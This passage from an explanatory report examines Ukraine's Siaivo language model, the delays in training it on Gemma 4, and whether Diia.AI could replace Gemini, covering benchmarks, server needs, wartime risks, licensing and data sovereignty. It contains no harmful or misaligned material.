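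The spring target was probably never realistic for a useful public model. In June, Andrii Zhelezniak of Kyivstar told Економічна правда that the team was finishing a 4-billion-parameter model, mainly to practise training, testing and tuning before the larger, more expensive one. The small model went into closed testing with four expert committees, according to Главком's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026).

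The team then decided to skip a planned medium-sized model and build the large one on Gemma 4, which Google had since released. This should produce a better model, but the team had to adapt the finished Ukrainian tokenizer again. Reports from August still called Siaivo a Gemma 3 model, but they may have been out of date or describing the prototype.

There was no known public release of the large model by early December 2026. NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026) reported on 28 October that the model and its data were due out in January. On 9 November, InternetUA reported that the project was still looking for volunteers to compare automatically recognised text with the original scans. The project would have to work very quickly to check that text and train on it by the end of December, so much of it will probably go into later versions.

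### Is there a date for moving Diia.AI?

Ukraine cannot currently replace Gemini with a model it runs itself, but Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine in March that the ministry would integrate the national model first into Diia.AI and later into a tutor in the school app Mriia. In August, InternetUA also listed Diia.AI among the services that Siaivo would support.

Ferchuk seemed to contradict this the next day, in Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*. Asked whether people would use the model through the app or a separate interface, she said she didn't think it would be connected to Diia. She probably meant where the public could try the test version. The ministry could release Siaivo on its own website in January and still use it to run Diia.AI later.

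A second model, "Diia AI LLM", could also replace Gemini. In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation agreed to work with Beyond.pl, a Polish data centre company, on small models for particular fields, according to the ministry's *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026). One would help draft court decisions. Diia AI LLM would be trained on data about government services and run the AI services in Diia. The announcement gave no completion date, and the ministry hasn't explained whether Diia AI LLM would be a smaller version of Siaivo, a complement to it or an alternative.

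The specialised model may suit Diia.AI better, because the assistant does not need Siaivo's knowledge of history and literature. Whichever model it chose, the ministry would have to test it on real requests, harden it against attacks and find servers for it. Gemini will therefore probably remain in Diia.AI for much of 2027, even if Siaivo is released on time.

### Training abroad and running abroad

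Kyivstar is training Siaivo on Google's computers outside Ukraine, and Beyond.pl is to supply the processors for the Diia model. Using other companies' computers for training creates a much smaller dependence than running the finished assistant on them, because the assistant would need them for every message. If Google withdrew its computers halfway through training, the project would be late and might have to redo some of the work. Once training is over, Kyivstar can copy the parameters to Ukraine and no longer needs Google's computers.

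Training exposes whatever the developers put into the training set, while running the assistant exposes what citizens type. Service descriptions are public, so a Polish server could hold them with little risk. Real chats would be riskier, but they are the obvious material for teaching a model how Ukrainians ask for services. The ministry said the Beyond.pl arrangement would avoid "the risk of data leakage" but didn't say whether the training data would include users' messages. Invented or thoroughly anonymised requests would be safer.

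Total Telecom reported that the project would store and process sensitive national data within Ukraine. To do that while training the model on Google's machines, the developers would have to keep such data out of the training set or train on it separately in Ukraine.

### How good does the model have to be?

Kyslyi told 24 Канал in June that it was hard to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic on the quality of answers, but that open models were good enough for most tasks. He argued that a small Gemma 4 model connected to the right sources would answer with the right context.

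Published tests mostly support him, though none compares Gemma with Gemini on government services. The nearest comparisons are these:

| Ukrainian task | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling, 347 questions | Llama 4 Maverick 57.3%, Mistral Large 3 51.0%, Nemotron Super 3 27.7% | Amazon's Nova Pro 42.9% |
| Predicting the outcome of court cases (macro-F1) | Nemotron Super 3 23% | Nova Pro 44% |

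The grammar results come from *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) and the court results from *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026). Training a weaker model on the task can make up for its weakness. In Radchenko and Drushchak's tests of name detection, a trained Gemma 3 did better than GPT-4o given only instructions. The ministry could gain the same advantage by training a model it controls.

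Nemotron's results show how much the choice of metric matters. It got 62% of court outcomes right, but its macro-F1, a score that gives every type of outcome equal weight, was only 23%, which means that it usually guessed the most common outcome. A Diia model could look accurate in the same way if it handled residence certificates well but failed on every rare request.

Diia.AI's main job is sorting requests by service, which is similar to one of the easier tasks in the same benchmark, sorting court cases by type. Models with only 8 billion parameters did that task almost perfectly. Size also didn't reliably predict quality in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), where a model with 120 billion parameters beat one with 675 billion on all three tasks at a third of the cost.

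The assistant also has to answer from service descriptions, which mainly requires reading comprehension. In *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89% on a Ukrainian reading test before any adaptation, but only 67% on general knowledge. The lower general knowledge score matters less for Diia.AI because its software supplies the facts.

INSAIT reported that the 12-billion-parameter MamayLM did well against GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on factual questions in Ukrainian. This is weaker evidence because INSAIT wrote the test and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the answers, and a Google model may grade the style of another Google model more favorably. GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also well behind current closed models.

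In August 2026 the ministry's AI centre, the Ukrainian Catholic University and the language technology group lang-uk launched a national ranking of models, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Якість роботи LLM з українською мовою почали оцінювати за єдиною методикою* reported. The ranking covers translation, summaries, school exams and following instructions. Tests on administrative procedures and personal data, which would help most in deciding whether to replace Gemini, are only planned.

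The ministry doesn't need to wait for them. It could already compare a Gemma-based model, INSAIT's MamayLM 2.0, with Gemini on its test messages from the launch. MamayLM 2.0 comes in versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Ukraine's economy ministry already uses a Gemma-based system for licensing, so the state has some experience with such models.

### How much hardware would Diia.AI need?

Diia.AI would need surprisingly little. At the earlier estimate of 36 million messages a year, it would receive about 1.1 messages a second on average. Suppose the busiest moments bring ten times as many. At the 5,500 tokens per message assumed earlier, the model would have to process about 63,000 tokens a second. A model needs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so with 27 billion parameters:

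63,000 × 2 × 27 billion ≈ 3.4 quadrillion calculations a second

NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight processors, can do about 18 quadrillion calculations a second at the usual precision. Real systems reach only part of that, especially while generating answers, but one server might be enough. A second server in another city would provide a backup. Together they would draw up to about 28 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen electric kettles.

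Tsvok said the national model would be 2.5 to 3 times cheaper than foreign ones. He gave no calculation, but if he was right, running Diia.AI would cost about $160,000 to $190,000 a year instead of the $475,000 estimated for Gemini 3.5 Flash at list prices.

Ukraine has three larger plans for AI computing:

| Project | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Factory | The ministry, with NVIDIA | Launch planned for 2026; the state had bought some equipment by June |
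| Kyivstar's computing capacity | Kyivstar, its parent company VEON and the economy ministry | Memorandum signed in June; Kyivstar was still weighing its options in August |
| Large sovereign data centre | The ministry and private investors | Announced in October; the ministry still has to hold a tender |

The AI Factory is the most likely place to run Diia.AI's model because the state would control it, but it isn't known to have opened. Kyivstar's project is mainly for other customers. Its chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said that the military was the biggest user of AI in Ukraine and that military computing could not run abroad (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026, *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*). The first phase of Kyivstar's project could need at least 3 to 5 megawatts and tens of millions of dollars. Two servers for Diia.AI would use about 1% of that power,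 so the ministry doesn't have to wait for any of the large projects to finish.

### Power cuts, missiles and American chips

Running the model in Ukraine would reverse part of what the country did in 2022, when it sent state data abroad to protect it from missiles. Ferchuk wrote for РБК-Україна in November that Ukraine had moved its key data centres underground. This helps protect them from missiles, but the servers would also need generators and fuel in case the power grid is damaged. Diia's own servers already need the same protection, so running the model in the same buildings would add little risk.

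A large data centre would be expensive and hard to hide, and it would use a lot of electricity. Destroying it could set back training for years. Diia.AI would be safer on a few small servers spread around the country, with a copy of the model ready to start in an EU cloud. That copy would be used only in an emergency, but requests would then go abroad again.

The chips come from an American company, and the US government controls their export. A ban on new sales would affect Ukraine more slowly than losing Gemini would. The servers Ukraine already had would keep running, and the ministry would have years to look for replacements, though repairs and software updates would become harder sooner. Kyivstar trains Siaivo on Google's own TPU chips, which are mostly available through Google's cloud, so the team would need to adapt its training software before it could continue elsewhere.

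### What would Google still control?

Google couldn't switch off a copy of Gemma on a Ukrainian server, but its legal control over that copy would depend on the version. Google released Gemma 3 under its own terms of use, which also cover any model made from it. The terms ban certain uses. If a user breaks them, Google can end the user's licence, and the user must then delete the model. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious technical way to do this on someone else's server.

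Gemma 3's terms forbid automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as social welfare. Diia could probably use a Gemma 3 model to explain a benefit, but perhaps not to decide who gets it. The state would also have to pass these restrictions on to everyone who downloaded Siaivo, which would make it less open than "open source" suggests.

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with no list of banned uses. Google can't revoke the licence if it objects to how Ukraine uses the model. If Siaivo does run on Gemma 4, the change of model that delayed it will have removed most of Google's legal control over it.

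Ukraine would still depend on Google for future versions of Gemma. If Google stopped releasing them, Siaivo would gradually fall behind, and Ukraine would have to repeat the adaptation with another model family, such as Mistral. The Ukrainian data would still be useful because engineers can train any model on it, so it may be the most durable part of the project.

### Options between Gemini and full independence

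The ministry doesn't have to choose between today's arrangement and a complete replacement:

| Option | What leaves Ukraine | Who could stop the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in the EU, as now | Masked requests | Google or the US government | Depends on masking and on Google |
| Gemini on servers in Ukraine | Nothing, if the system is sealed off | Google, when the licence or hardware needs renewing | Google isn't known to have offered it to Ukraine |
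| Local model for personal matters, Gemini for general questions | General questions | Google or Washington, for the Gemini part only | Software has to sort the messages correctly |
| Local model, with Gemini as a backup | Nothing, except during failures | Nobody remotely, for the main model | The ministry has to run and secure the model |

Google sells a version of Gemini that customers can run in their own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. The most isolated form runs without a connection to Google. Using it would keep requests in Ukraine and preserve Gemini's quality, but the ministry still couldn't inspect the parameters or keep the model forever. It would cost much more than free tokens. Kyslyi's rule that Ukraine prefers models it can run on its own servers might allow this option, depending on whether the licence let Google end the service.

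Splitting the messages is cheaper but difficult, because Diia would have to recognise which ones contain personal information, and it would make the same kinds of mistakes as masking does. For example, a wounded soldier's question about payments is both general and personal. The safest rule would be to send everything to the local model first and pass a question to Gemini only if the local model can't answer it and detects nothing personal in it. The local model could also rewrite the question in general terms, leaving out the soldier's village and brigade.

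Under that rule, though, Gemini would get only a small share of the messages, mostly the difficult ones. The ministry would have to decide whether better answers to those messages justified maintaining and securing two systems. If the local model handled nearly everything, keeping Gemini only as a backup would be simpler.

### Sovereignty without isolation

Dmytro Sholomko, who ran Google's Ukrainian office for many years, argues in *Суверенність без ізоляції* (2026), a column for the news site LB.ua, that Ukraine needs broad access to the world's best technology and should develop sovereign AI where national security, strategic interests or critical data require control. He thinks it would be a mistake either to accept dependence on foreign companies or to build a closed national system. Sholomko now advises the head of the public broadcaster Suspilne and co-founded an alliance of Ukrainian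 media working with AI.

His background is a reason for caution, since Google benefits when countries are open to foreign technology. But his argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and he accepts the case for domestic AI in the areas where the ministry's case is strongest.

The ministry makes a broader case for a national model. Tsvok told RBC-Ukraine that foreign models lack a deep understanding of Ukraine, that Russia is trying to "poison" the models on the market with its own version of events, and that a national model would be cheaper and keep data in the country. The first two reasons matter much less for an assistant that issues residence certificates, whose facts come from Ukrainian law and state registers, than for a school tutor that answers questions about Crimea.

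For Diia.AI, the strongest reason is therefore the data. Sholomko's test supports a similar conclusion, because home addresses, family details and soldiers' injuries are easy to count as critical data during a war, unlike a service centre's opening hours. Kyslyi and Sholomko disagree mainly about general questions. Kyslyi wants even non-personal data to stay in Ukraine, while Sholomko's approach would allow such questions to be sent to whichever foreign model answers them best.
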